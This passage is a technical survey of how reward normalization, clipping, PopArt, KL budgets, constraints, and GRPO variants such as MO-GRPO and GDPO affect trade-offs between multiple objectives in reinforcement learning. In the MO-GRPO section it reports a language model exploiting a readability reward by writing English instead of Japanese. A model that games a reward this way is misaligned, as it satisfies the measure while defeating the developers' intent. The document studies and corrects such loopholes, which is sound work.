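*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which concerns medical language models, avoids the drift by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from a reference set, and keeping them fixed. The exchange rate between rewards then stays constant, but it depends on which examples the developers put in the reference set.

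### The danger of subtracting a mean at every step

Subtracting a mean reward at every step shifts all the rewards by a constant, so it can change the best policy when episodes differ in length.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it finishes its round, and no other reward. A direct route of 50 steps has a return of −50, and a detour of 200 steps has a return of −200. The mean reward is −1, so subtracting it turns every reward into 0. Both routes now have a return of 0, and the reward no longer favors finishing.

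The problem can be worse if penalties vary between actions. If the reward is −1.5 per step for driving and −0.5 for waiting, and the running mean is −1, then subtracting the mean gives the robot −0.5 for driving and +0.5 for waiting. It gets more reward by standing still than by finishing the round. As it waits, the running mean rises towards −0.5 and the normalized reward for waiting falls towards 0, so waiting still carries no penalty.

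None of this applies to a task that never ends, because every policy then gets the same number of steps. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends subtracting the average reward in such tasks. In one example, an agent goes around a loop of three states and earns 3 points once per lap, or 1 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the state values run from 98.99 to 101.01. After subtracting the average reward, they run from −1.01 to 1.01. The differences that matter for choosing actions stay the same, but a network no longer has to learn a large common offset first.

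An inaccurate average does little harm there, because an error of $k$ shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, which can slow learning but doesn't change the ranking of actions. Such errors are common when the agent learns from another policy's data. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) explains that a simple running average doesn't converge to the right value on such data, and tests a correction based on the agent's prediction errors.

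Dividing without subtracting avoids the danger in tasks that end. Despite its name, the Gymnasium function only divides, as does the code in MOMAland, a library for problems with several agents and several objectives.

### Clipping and PopArt

Clipping raises any reward below a lower limit to that limit and reduces any reward above an upper limit to that limit. It requires no reward statistics, but the trade-off between rewards is no longer fixed, because a reward's effective weight shrinks the further it lies beyond a limit.

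Suppose that in one step the robot can deliver either 10 parcels to a block of flats, using 0.5 kWh, or one parcel to a house, using 0.2 kWh. With a penalty of 4 parcels per kWh, the flats are worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the house 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the designer clips each reward to between −1 and 1 before applying the weights, the 10 parcels count as 1 and the energy figures stay the same. The flats are now worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot avoids them and visits only houses.

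Clipping became familiar through DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that this makes the agent maximize how often it gets rewards instead of their total. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet only 25, but clipping reduces both to 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer ghosts.

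Their alternative, PopArt, normalizes what the network has to predict without changing the rewards. The network produces a normalized prediction $g$, and the program converts it back to the original units as $\sigma g + \mu$. For each new target, the program takes three steps:

1. It updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the running formulas.
2. It adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction in the original units stays the same.
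3. It trains the network on the error in normalized units.

The second step is what distinguishes PopArt from an ordinary running normalization. Suppose $\mu$ is 20, $\sigma$ is 10 and the network's normalized prediction for some state is 3, which means 50 points. If $\mu$ rises to 40 and $\sigma$ to 20, the same output would suddenly mean 100 points. PopArt changes it to

$$g_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma g + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} = \frac{30 + 20 - 40}{20} = 0.5$$

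which still means 50. PopArt adds the mean back after subtracting it, so it doesn't remove the reason to finish an episode.

The agent learned to hunt ghosts when PopArt replaced clipping, and it did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. It scored lower in *Time Pilot* because it went after a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything and collected more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead, a short horizon that clipping happened to compensate for.

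An agent with several objectives can use PopArt separately for each, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) does for networks with several value predictions. If the designer has the agent convert the predictions back to their original units before weighting them, she keeps her exchange rate. If she has it add up the normalized predictions, each weight is divided by that objective's running standard deviation, so the exchange rate again drifts as the standard deviation changes.

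### Normalizing before or after the sum

The same decision arises when training uses advantages, which measure how much better an action or answer scored than the average of those it is compared with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers often use for language models, generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. With several rewards, it can normalize the weighted sum or each reward separately.

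Rownak and colleagues compare the two. Let $G_i$ be an episode's return on objective $i$, $\mu_i$ its average over the group and $s_i$ its standard deviation. Normalizing after the sum gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{after}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i w_i\,(G_i - \mu_i)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sum. All the objectives have the same divisor, so the ratios between the weights stay as the designer set them. Normalizing before the sum gives

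$$\hat{A}_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}\,(G_i - \mu_i)$$

which has effective weights proportional to $w_i/s_i$. These change as the policy changes. If every $s_i$ is different, the effective weights match the intended ones only when a single objective has all the weight. The distortion has a limit: if the largest $s_i$ is $\kappa$ times the smallest, no weight changes by more than a factor of $\kappa$ after rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

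Suppose the robot's designer values a kilowatt-hour at 3 parcels and so sets weights of 0.25 on parcels and 0.75 on energy. In a group with one episode from each of the five policies, the standard deviations are 13.0 parcels and 2.87 kWh. Normalizing after the sum keeps the rate at 3 parcels per kWh and favours C. Normalizing each reward before summing multiplies the rate by 4.5, to 13.6 parcels per kWh, which makes the effective weights 0.07 and 0.93 and favours B.

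*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) keeps the objectives' advantages separate for its training method but divides them all by the same number, chosen so that their sum has a variance of 1. This also preserves the ratios.

Other researchers recommend normalizing each reward first. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does this to prevent scale imbalances, and *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that one of its two rewards dominated when they were combined before normalization. The two recommendations start from different situations. Rownak and colleagues had already divided their six costs by fixed reference values, so their weights had a meaning worth preserving. In *Two is better than one*, one reward runs from 0 to 1 and the other has a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Equal weights on the raw rewards don't express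 anyone's priorities, so normalizing each reward replaces one arbitrary exchange rate with another that at least lets both rewards have an influence.

Normalizing the sum preserves the exchange rate between rewards only within a group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns a small bonus. On a prompt where half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1. On an easier prompt where all the answers are correct, only the bonus varies. If its standard deviation is 0.01, an answer that scores 0.01 points above average also gets an advantage of 1. Training then reinforces a slightly shorter answer on the easier prompt as strongly as a correct answer on the harder one.

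*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), on training agents to plan tasks on mobile phones, addresses this with a minimum divisor. The paper rejects separate normalization because it changes the effective weights and can alter which attempt ranks higher. Instead, when the agent already succeeds reliably and is learning to be more efficient, the program divides by at least

$$\sigma_{\text{anchor}} = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

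This minimum is the standard deviation of a success-or-failure reward with success rate $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the minimum is 0.3, and the answer that was 0.01 points better than average gets an advantage of about 0.03 instead of 1.

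## Training experiments in control and robotics

Instead of normalizing rewards, a designer can leave them in their original units and limit how far each objective may move the policy in a single update. Abdolmaleki and colleagues proposed this method, called MO-MPO, in 2020 to let designers express preferences that don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Many of the same researchers revised the idea a year later.

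### One budget per objective

MO-MPO measures how far a policy moves by its KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ:

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The designer gives each objective $k$ a KL budget $\varepsilon_k$. Training then repeats four steps:

1. For each objective, a network estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the return on that objective if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy.
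2. For each objective, the program chooses a temperature $\eta_k$ that keeps the average KL divergence from the current policy within the budget.
3. It uses that temperature to compute an improved action distribution for that objective alone, where $\pi$ is the current policy and the sum runs over all actions $b$:

$$q_k(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\;e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}}{\sum_b \pi(b|s)\;e^{Q_k(s,b)/\eta_k}}$$

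4. It fits one new policy to all these distributions, with a separate limit on the total change.

The temperature adjusts to the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies a reward by 20, $Q_k$ and the temperature that meets the same budget both become 20 times as large. Their ratio in the exponent stays the same, and so does the policy.

### What a budget expresses

Abdolmaleki and colleagues call budgets more intuitive than weights because a designer can choose them without knowing the scale of each reward. They recommend equal budgets for equally important objectives, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and a larger budget for the main task than for penalties. They base this advice on experience and didn't test whether users found budgets easier to set.

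If weights are read as importance, a budget defines that importance as how much an objective may influence each update. But it doesn't let the designer specify what a kilowatt-hour is worth.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses only between C and D, currently with even odds, and each objective has a budget of 0.01. The distribution for parcels then gives D a probability of 57%, and the distribution for energy gives it 43%. The best fit to both is their average, so the robot stays at 50%. The same would happen if D delivered 400 more parcels than C instead of 4. With only two options, the result depends on which option each objective favors and on its budget, but not on the size of the gain.

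If the designer cuts the energy budget to 0.002, the first update raises the probability of D to 52%. After repeated updates, the robot chooses D on more than 99% of shifts, again whether D delivers 4 more parcels or 400.

For small budgets, one can work out the exchange rate that each update applies. The temperature is approximately

$$\eta_k \approx \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon_k}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of $Q_k$ over the actions the current policy takes. Each update therefore acts like a weighted sum with effective weights proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}/\sigma_k$. At even odds between C and D, the standard deviations are 2 parcels and 1 kWh, so equal budgets imply 2 parcels per kWh, exactly the rate at which C and D tie. If D delivered 400 more parcels, the implied rate would rise to 200, and they would tie again.

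MO-MPO with small budgets is thus close to dividing each objective's advantages by their standard deviation before adding them. As the policy changes, its implied exchange rate drifts in the same way. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that their method resembles adaptive normalization and that a set of budgets doesn't directly correspond to particular weights.

### Multiplying one reward by 20

Their simplest test has three actions, left, right and up, and two rewards. They compared MO-MPO with a weighted sum that used the same training method. Both methods chose up when the two rewards were preferred equally, right when the first was preferred and left when the second was preferred.

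Abdolmaleki and colleagues then multiplied the first reward by 20. Policies trained on the weighted sum now went right under all three preferences, while MO-MPO's policies stayed the same. For the preference that favoured the second reward, the multiplication turned weights of 0.1 and 0.9 into effective weights of 0.69 and 0.31, which favour the first.

A designer who knew about the factor of 20 could have divided the first weight by 20 and recovered the original policies. The test therefore shows the harm from an unnoticed change of scale, but it doesn't show that MO-MPO makes better trade-offs when the designer knows the scales.

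As the researchers raised MO-MPO's second budget from 0 to 0.01, the agent went from always choosing right, through mixtures of right and up, to always choosing up. With weights, training quickly settled on a single action. In Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten points on the front, while the sweep of 101 weight settings found eight. But MO-MPO had 303 runs, because the researchers tried 101 budget ratios at each of three budgets for the time objective.

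### How hypervolume depends on the reference point

For larger tasks, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared whole sets of policies by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with three objectives) between the policies found and a poor reference point.

A change of units multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, provided the reference point is converted too, so it doesn't affect which set has the larger hypervolume. But choosing a different reference point can change which set is larger by this measure. Suppose one search for robot policies misses B and another misses E. The table gives their hypervolumes with a reference point of 0 parcels and either 10 or 100 kWh.

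| Policies found | Reference at 10 kWh | Reference at 100 kWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 327 | 4,377 |
| All except B | 287 | 4,337 |
| All except E | 326 | 4,286 |

With the reference at 10 kWh, missing B is much worse than missing E. Moving the reference to 100 kWh makes missing E the worse of the two, even though the policies are the same, because E's one extra parcel now counts over a range of 91 kWh.

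### Results on simulated and real robots

In the main test, a simulated humanoid with 21 joints received a reward for running fast and a penalty for the size of its actions. To test the effect of scale, Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 10. They used three settings per method and three runs per setting.

| Hypervolume, in millions | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal penalty | 5.0 | 5.9 |
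| Ten times the penalty | 26 | 69 |
| Ten times the penalty, converted to the original units | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Both methods have larger hypervolumes in the second row, but the researchers also moved the reference point from −10,000 to −100,000 on the penalty axis, which would make the hypervolume of the same policies ten times larger. The last row divides by 10 to correct for this. With this correction, the weighted sum's hypervolume fell by about half and MO-MPO's rose by 17%.

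Since the change of scale shouldn't affect MO-MPO, that rise gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. It is about as large as MO-MPO's lead at the normal penalty, which makes the lead weak evidence. The weighted sum's loss is much larger, but it is expected, because multiplying the penalty by 10 raised the penalty's effective weights from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 to about 0.09, 0.34 and 0.53.

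A larger comparison on the same task used 100 settings per method, with one run each. Midway through training, MO-MPO's hypervolume was 3.3 million and the weighted sum's was 1.1 million. By the end, they were 7.1 million and 6.4 million, so part of MO-MPO's advantage here seems to be that it learns faster. The researchers had limited the penalty weight to between 0 and 0.15, so they already had a good idea of the right scale.

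How the designer implements a weighted sum can matter even more. The version in these tests learned a separate $Q_k$ for each objective and then weighted them. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained one network on the summed reward instead, the hypervolume was 2.2 million, compared with 26 million for separate networks and 69 million for MO-MPO.

On a simulated robot hand, MO-MPO did slightly better than the weighted sum at pressing a block (16.4 against 16.2) and turning a dial (15.4 against 14.4) while avoiding hard collisions. The methods tied on a task whose three objectives were aligned and had similar scales. A real robot arm learned to insert a peg while limiting the force on its wrist. MO-MPO improved both objectives throughout training, while the weighted sum mainly improved one at first. However, each training curve comes from a single policy.

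When a humanoid had to imitate recorded human movement, the weighted sum had a higher hypervolume than MO-MPO (3.86 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.41 × 10⁻⁶). This task had five objectives, and the researchers could do only a handful of runs. They argue that the weighted sum gained hypervolume from policies that gave joint velocity far too much or too little priority, and that MO-MPO's movements looked closer to the recordings. The objection is fair, because hypervolume can reward extreme policies that nobody wants, but it also makes the hypervolumes that favour MO-MPO less convincing.

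### From budgets back to weights

In 2021, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* introduced a successor called DiME. It still computes one action distribution per objective, but the preferences enter only when it fits the new policy, as weights $\alpha_k$ on those distributions:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k \sum_a q_k(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

The paper calls these weights more interpretable than KL budgets. With small, equal budgets, doubling $\alpha_k$ doubles an objective's influence on the update, whereas doubling a budget in MO-MPO multiplies that influence by only about 1.4. DiME's weights set each objective's influence, so they don't fix an exchange rate either. The method is independent of reward scale only if the program adjusts each temperature to meet a KL budget. With fixed temperatures, rescaling a reward would change the policy.

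DiME's developers repeated the test on the running humanoid with the penalty multiplied by ten, using two preference settings and three runs of each. DiME performed about equally well at both scales. The weighted sum had done better with a penalty weight of 0.05 than with the other setting at the normal scale, but with the larger penalty, the same weight produced no task reward.

### Preserving the designer's ratios

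Other robotics researchers want to keep the relative weights that the reward function gives each objective. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (September 2025) does this by dividing every objective's advantages by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum.

A later step can override those rates, however. The method divides rewards into tasks, such as running at the right speed, and regularizers, such as penalties on torque. It computes a gradient for each reward, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that reward fastest. If a regularizer's gradient $g_r$ opposes a task's gradient $g_t$, the method removes the opposing part:

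$$g_r \leftarrow g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}\,g_t$$

With a single task reward and exact gradients, the combined update then raises the task reward until it reaches a local maximum. The regularizers can influence the update only in ways that don't reduce the task reward. If parcels were the robot's task and energy a regularizer, training would move from C to D and then to E, whatever the exchange rate. With noisy gradients and limited training, a real robot may stop before that point.

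The new method improved the final reward by an average of 4.6% on 13 simulated robot tasks compared with PPO, a standard training method that used the summed reward. The new method did better on ten of the tasks, with statistically significant gains on four and a significant loss on one. On two tasks with extra objectives, the average improvements were 79.7% for a running humanoid and 2.6% for a throwing one.

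The ratio-preserving step probably wasn't the main reason. A version that had separate predictions and losses for each reward but didn't remove opposing gradients gained only 2.1% on the 13 tasks and lost 12% on the other two. The paper didn't report a test against separate normalization, so its results don't show how much preserving the ratios helps.

### Do agents respond to their weights?

All these methods assume that a trained agent behaves according to its weights. In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this assumption on agents that take the weights as an input. They call this property controllability and measure it with the rank correlation described earlier. They ran the tests in a competitive version of Snake, a simplified battle game between two teams, and Tetris.

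| Game | Objective | Correlation between weight and return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eat food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | −0.655 |
| Battle game | Gain experience | 0.737 |
| Battle game | Avoid dying | 0.520 |
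| Battle game | Destroy towers | 0.056 |

Six of the nine objectives clearly responded in the right direction, and one clearly responded in the wrong direction. The rewards differed greatly in size. In Snake, a collision subtracted 1 point and eating remains added 0.01, so at equal weights one collision cancelled the reward for eating remains a hundred times. That could help explain why the weight on remains had so little effect. But reward size alone doesn't predict how well a weight controls behavior, because gaining experience had the smallest reward in the battle game and the highest correlation.

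A correlation below 1 can occur even when training succeeds. The three weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the other two, and the ratio between those two varied across the 30 settings. In Snake, the amount of remains also depends on how the other snakes behave, whereas the theoretical result that a higher weight can't lower the best policy's return assumes a fixed environment.

Hypervolume would not have shown these differences. In the battle game, the agent that took weights as an input had a hypervolume of 0.37, while an ordinary PPO agent that did not use them had 1.33. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled each of the three objectives to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst values, so the largest possible hypervolume was $1.1^3$, or 1.331. The PPO agent almost reached it because it was close to the best result on all three objectives at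 once.

Controllability therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the battle game, the PPO agent also had a higher weighted score averaged over the possible weights, 2.31 against 1.69, so a user would usually have done better with it even though it ignored her preferences. In Tetris, the controllable agent had the higher hypervolume, 0.43 against 0.13, and a slightly higher average score. The study trained 30 agents for each combination of method and game but evaluated only the best one, so the correlations don't show how much controllability varies between runs.

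### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may care less about the exchange rate than about a result, such as using no more than 5 kWh per shift. She can then state the limit and let training find the weight, which in this setting is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the program updates the multiplier $\lambda$ on energy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \tau\,(\text{energy used} - 5)\right)$$

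where $\tau$ is a small step size. The robot then maximizes parcels minus $\lambda$ times energy.

With $\lambda$ at 0, the robot follows E and uses 9 kWh, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ passes 1/3, the robot switches to D, which uses 6 kWh, and $\lambda$ keeps rising. When $\lambda$ passes 2, the robot switches to C, which uses 4 kWh, and $\lambda$ falls again. The multiplier ends up close to 2, and the robot alternates between C and D, averaging 42 parcels and 5 kWh. Training therefore yields an exchange rate of 2 parcels per kilowatt-hour. The designer can also use this rate to work out how many more parcels the robot would deliver if she raised the limit slightly.

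Any limit between 4 and 6 kWh gives the same multiplier, so the designer could not use a fixed weight to distinguish a limit of 4.5 from one of 5.5. But the robot meets the limit only on average. If its battery holds 5 kWh, the battery runs out whenever the robot follows D. To prevent this, the designer would have to require that no shift use more than 5 kWh, which rules out D and leaves C as the best policy.

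Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use limits for non-negotiable requirements. A limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts, whereas a penalty weight can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of everything else in the sum. In one example, a neural network must have at least half its parameters set to zero. Searching for a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a method that adjusts the multiplier can meet the requirement in one. In another task, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of this target, but the adjustable multiplier did over a wide range of step sizes.

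They also argue that limits make developers easier to hold accountable than penalty weights do. Raising a limit is a visible change to a requirement, but lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. If a developer promises a maximum of 5 kWh, anyone can check whether the robot stays within that limit, whereas a penalty of 2 points per kWh sets no maximum to check.

Robotics researchers have begun to use this approach. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, distinguishes penalties whose weights the designer tunes in advance from those whose weights adapt during learning. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training the child-sized humanoid BRUCE to walk with limits on its energy use and gait asymmetry, while the other objectives, such as following the commanded speed, stayed in the reward. The paper reports that the robot used about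 2.3 times less energy than one trained with PPO and an ordinary weighted reward, and about 6 times less than one controlled by model predictive control, which plans movements with a model of the robot.

A larger energy penalty would also have reduced the PPO robot's energy use, so the saving alone doesn't show that limits work better than weights. A fair comparison would test how well the robots walk on the same energy. Huang and colleagues report robust walking, and they argue that an energy limit is easier to tune because it has a physical meaning. But they still had to tune the limit step by step.

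Abdolmaleki and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2020. A designer often can't say beforehand how much effort a robot needs for a task, so she doesn't know which limits it can meet. If she limits the delivery robot to 0.5 kWh, no policy can meet the limit and the multiplier keeps rising. If she allows 10 kWh, the limit has no effect and the robot follows E. The first mistake is easy to notice because the robot's energy use stays above the limit however long it trains.

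One solution is to measure what is attainable first, as in experiments with DiME that trained agents with help from an existing policy, the teacher. The required return was based on what full imitation of the teacher achieved, and the weight on imitation was adjusted during training. The agent copied the teacher while its return was below the required level and concentrated on the task once it was above. On all five tasks, agents trained this way learned much faster than agents trained from scratch and ended with better performance than pure imitation. With a weighted sum, none of the fixed weights tried on imitation beat training from scratch on the three humanoid tasks.

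A limit also gives the robot no incentive to use less energy than allowed. With 10 kWh allowed, the robot uses 3 kWh more under E than under D to deliver one extra parcel. That is acceptable if the designer only needs to protect a battery, but not if she pays for the electricity. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better, and she would still need an exchange rate between parcels and energy if the electricity came from the grid.

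## Training experiments with several rewards in language models

Developers can automatically check many properties of a language model's answers, such as whether an answer is correct, follows a required format or stays under a length limit. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train on rewards for several such properties as adding the rewards and then applying GRPO to the total.

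### Why the most variable reward dominates

Suppose a model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and answer $j$ earns $R_{k,j}$ on objective $k$. GRPO computes its advantage as

$$A_j = \frac{S_j - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}, \qquad S_j = \sum_k w_k R_{k,j}$$

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the answers have in common, so a reward affects the advantages only to the extent that it differs between answers. If the weights are all 1 and the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage is

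$$\text{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation within the group. This is a special case of a theorem in *MO-GRPO*, which appeared in September 2025. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward.

If the rewards conflict, training can lower the less variable one. For example, if the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the general form of the theorem gives the first reward a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so answers that score well on it tend to become less likely.

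A designer may well want the reward that varies more to dominate the sum, for example when answers differ a lot in safety and only slightly in style. It is a problem when one reward varies more only because of its units, or because nobody compared the scales before adding.

### MO-GRPO

Normalizing each reward before adding, as *MO-GRPO* does, gives each of two uncorrelated rewards a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its scale.

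The first test was a choice among 50 options with three noisy rewards. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 10 for the first reward to 0.1 for the third. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. The test shows that separate normalization limits the influence of noise. It can't show whether the method makes better trade-offs, because all three rewards favour the same options on average.

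The second test did involve a trade-off. Three models with about 3 billion parameters learned to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each trained model's translations with those from before training.

| Model | Accuracy before / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Readability before / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Judge prefers GRPO / MO-GRPO to the original |
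| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 66.0% / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 53.0% / 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 35.6% / 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability, the more variable reward, but lowered accuracy. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote English, which the readability formula scored highly. MO-GRPO avoided this. Oddly, with Qwen, MO-GRPO hardly changed either reward, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so the judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures.

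Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The researchers then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut GRPO's figure to 1.2%. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO's. Most of GRPO's disadvantage therefore came from a loophole in the readability reward. Normalization reduced the incentive to exploit the loophole, and the penalty mostly closed it.

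A third test combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. The paper calls this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but that depends on how much the designer values a point on each reward.

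The most informative comparison for choosing weights used fixed scales. The researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them constant during training. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but warn that other translation data have different statistics.

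### GDPO and the two-answer example

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a similar method, GDPO, which also normalizes the sums across the whole training batch. This keeps the size of the updates steady without changing the ratios between rewards.

Their main example has two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so that each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before the batch step |
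| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards, which removes the size of the gap between the totals when there are only two answers. As a result, it reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns a single reward, while GDPO reinforces the answer that earns both more strongly.

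However, this example concerns how strongly one prompt affects training compared with another. Both methods rank the two answers the same way. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, also gives the two cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1.

Liu and colleagues also count how many different advantages each method can produce, and take a higher count to mean a more precise training signal. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards in *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish between answers with the same total, whereas GDPO generally can. But if the weights are the designer's true exchange rates, two answers with the same total are equally good, and a method that distinguishes between them is applying different rates.

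Suppose one of four answers earns only reward 1, two earn only reward 2, and the last earns nothing. GRPO gives the three rewarded answers the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that earned reward 1 and 0.37 to each of the two that earned reward 2, only because fewer answers earned reward 1.

GDPO also doesn't produce the extra distinctions in every case. Liu and colleagues claim that it gives non-zero advantages in an example with three answers, where the first two earn only reward 1 and the third earns only reward 2. Each reward's separate advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they sum to zero for each answer, as under GRPO.

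### Tool calling and mathematics

The practical results don't depend on that argument. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They trained the models for 100 steps, five times with each method, and averaged the results on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
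| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though by less on the larger model. The 0% is surprising because omitting the division doesn't change the ratio between the rewards within a group. It may be because GRPO gives format a full-sized advantage when all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, whereas without the division, format differences remain small next to differences in correctness on other prompts.

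Three models trained for 500 steps on competition mathematics problems, earning one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO had fewer length violations than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. GDPO was also more accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on three with the 7-billion-parameter model, and on two, with one tie, with the 4-billion-parameter model.

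The largest accuracy gains over the other method were on AIME, a difficult math competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% against 23.1% and the largest scored 53.1% against 50.2%. The 2024 exam has only 30 questions, so the gap for the largest model is less than one question. With both methods, all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training, because shortening the answers made some of them wrong.

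A third experiment, on programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With three rewards, the methods produced code that passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

### What separate normalization does to a weight

GDPO applies the weights after normalizing each reward, so the effective weight is again $w_k/\sigma_k$, with a separate $\sigma_k$ for each prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on how many answers earn it. In a group of eight:

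| Answers that earn the reward | Standard deviation | Multiplier, $1/\sigma$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 7 | 0.354 | 2.83 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.463 | 2.16 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.518 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 1.87 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | no effect |

A reward that only one answer earns gets a multiplier about 1.5 times as large as a reward that four answers earn. In a group of 16, the largest ratio is about 2.1. The exchange rate between rewards therefore changes from prompt to prompt, depending on how many answers earn each one.

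This can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and only one of the eight, a correct one, is over the length limit. The weights are 1 for correctness and 0.75 for length. In the weighted sum, the long correct answer scores 1 and a short wrong answer scores 0.75. Under GDPO, their advantages are −0.92 and −0.67, so the wrong answer ranks higher. This happens at any length weight above 0.66, because the rarer event has the larger multiplier.

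With very large groups, the overall effect has a simple form. If a fraction $p$ of answers earns a reward, the average update from that reward follows the slope of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of $p$ itself. This curve is steep near 0 and 1. Raising compliance with the length limit from 98% to 99% of answers then counts about four times as much as raising accuracy from 50% to 51%. That may help explain why GDPO pushed length violations so close to zero.

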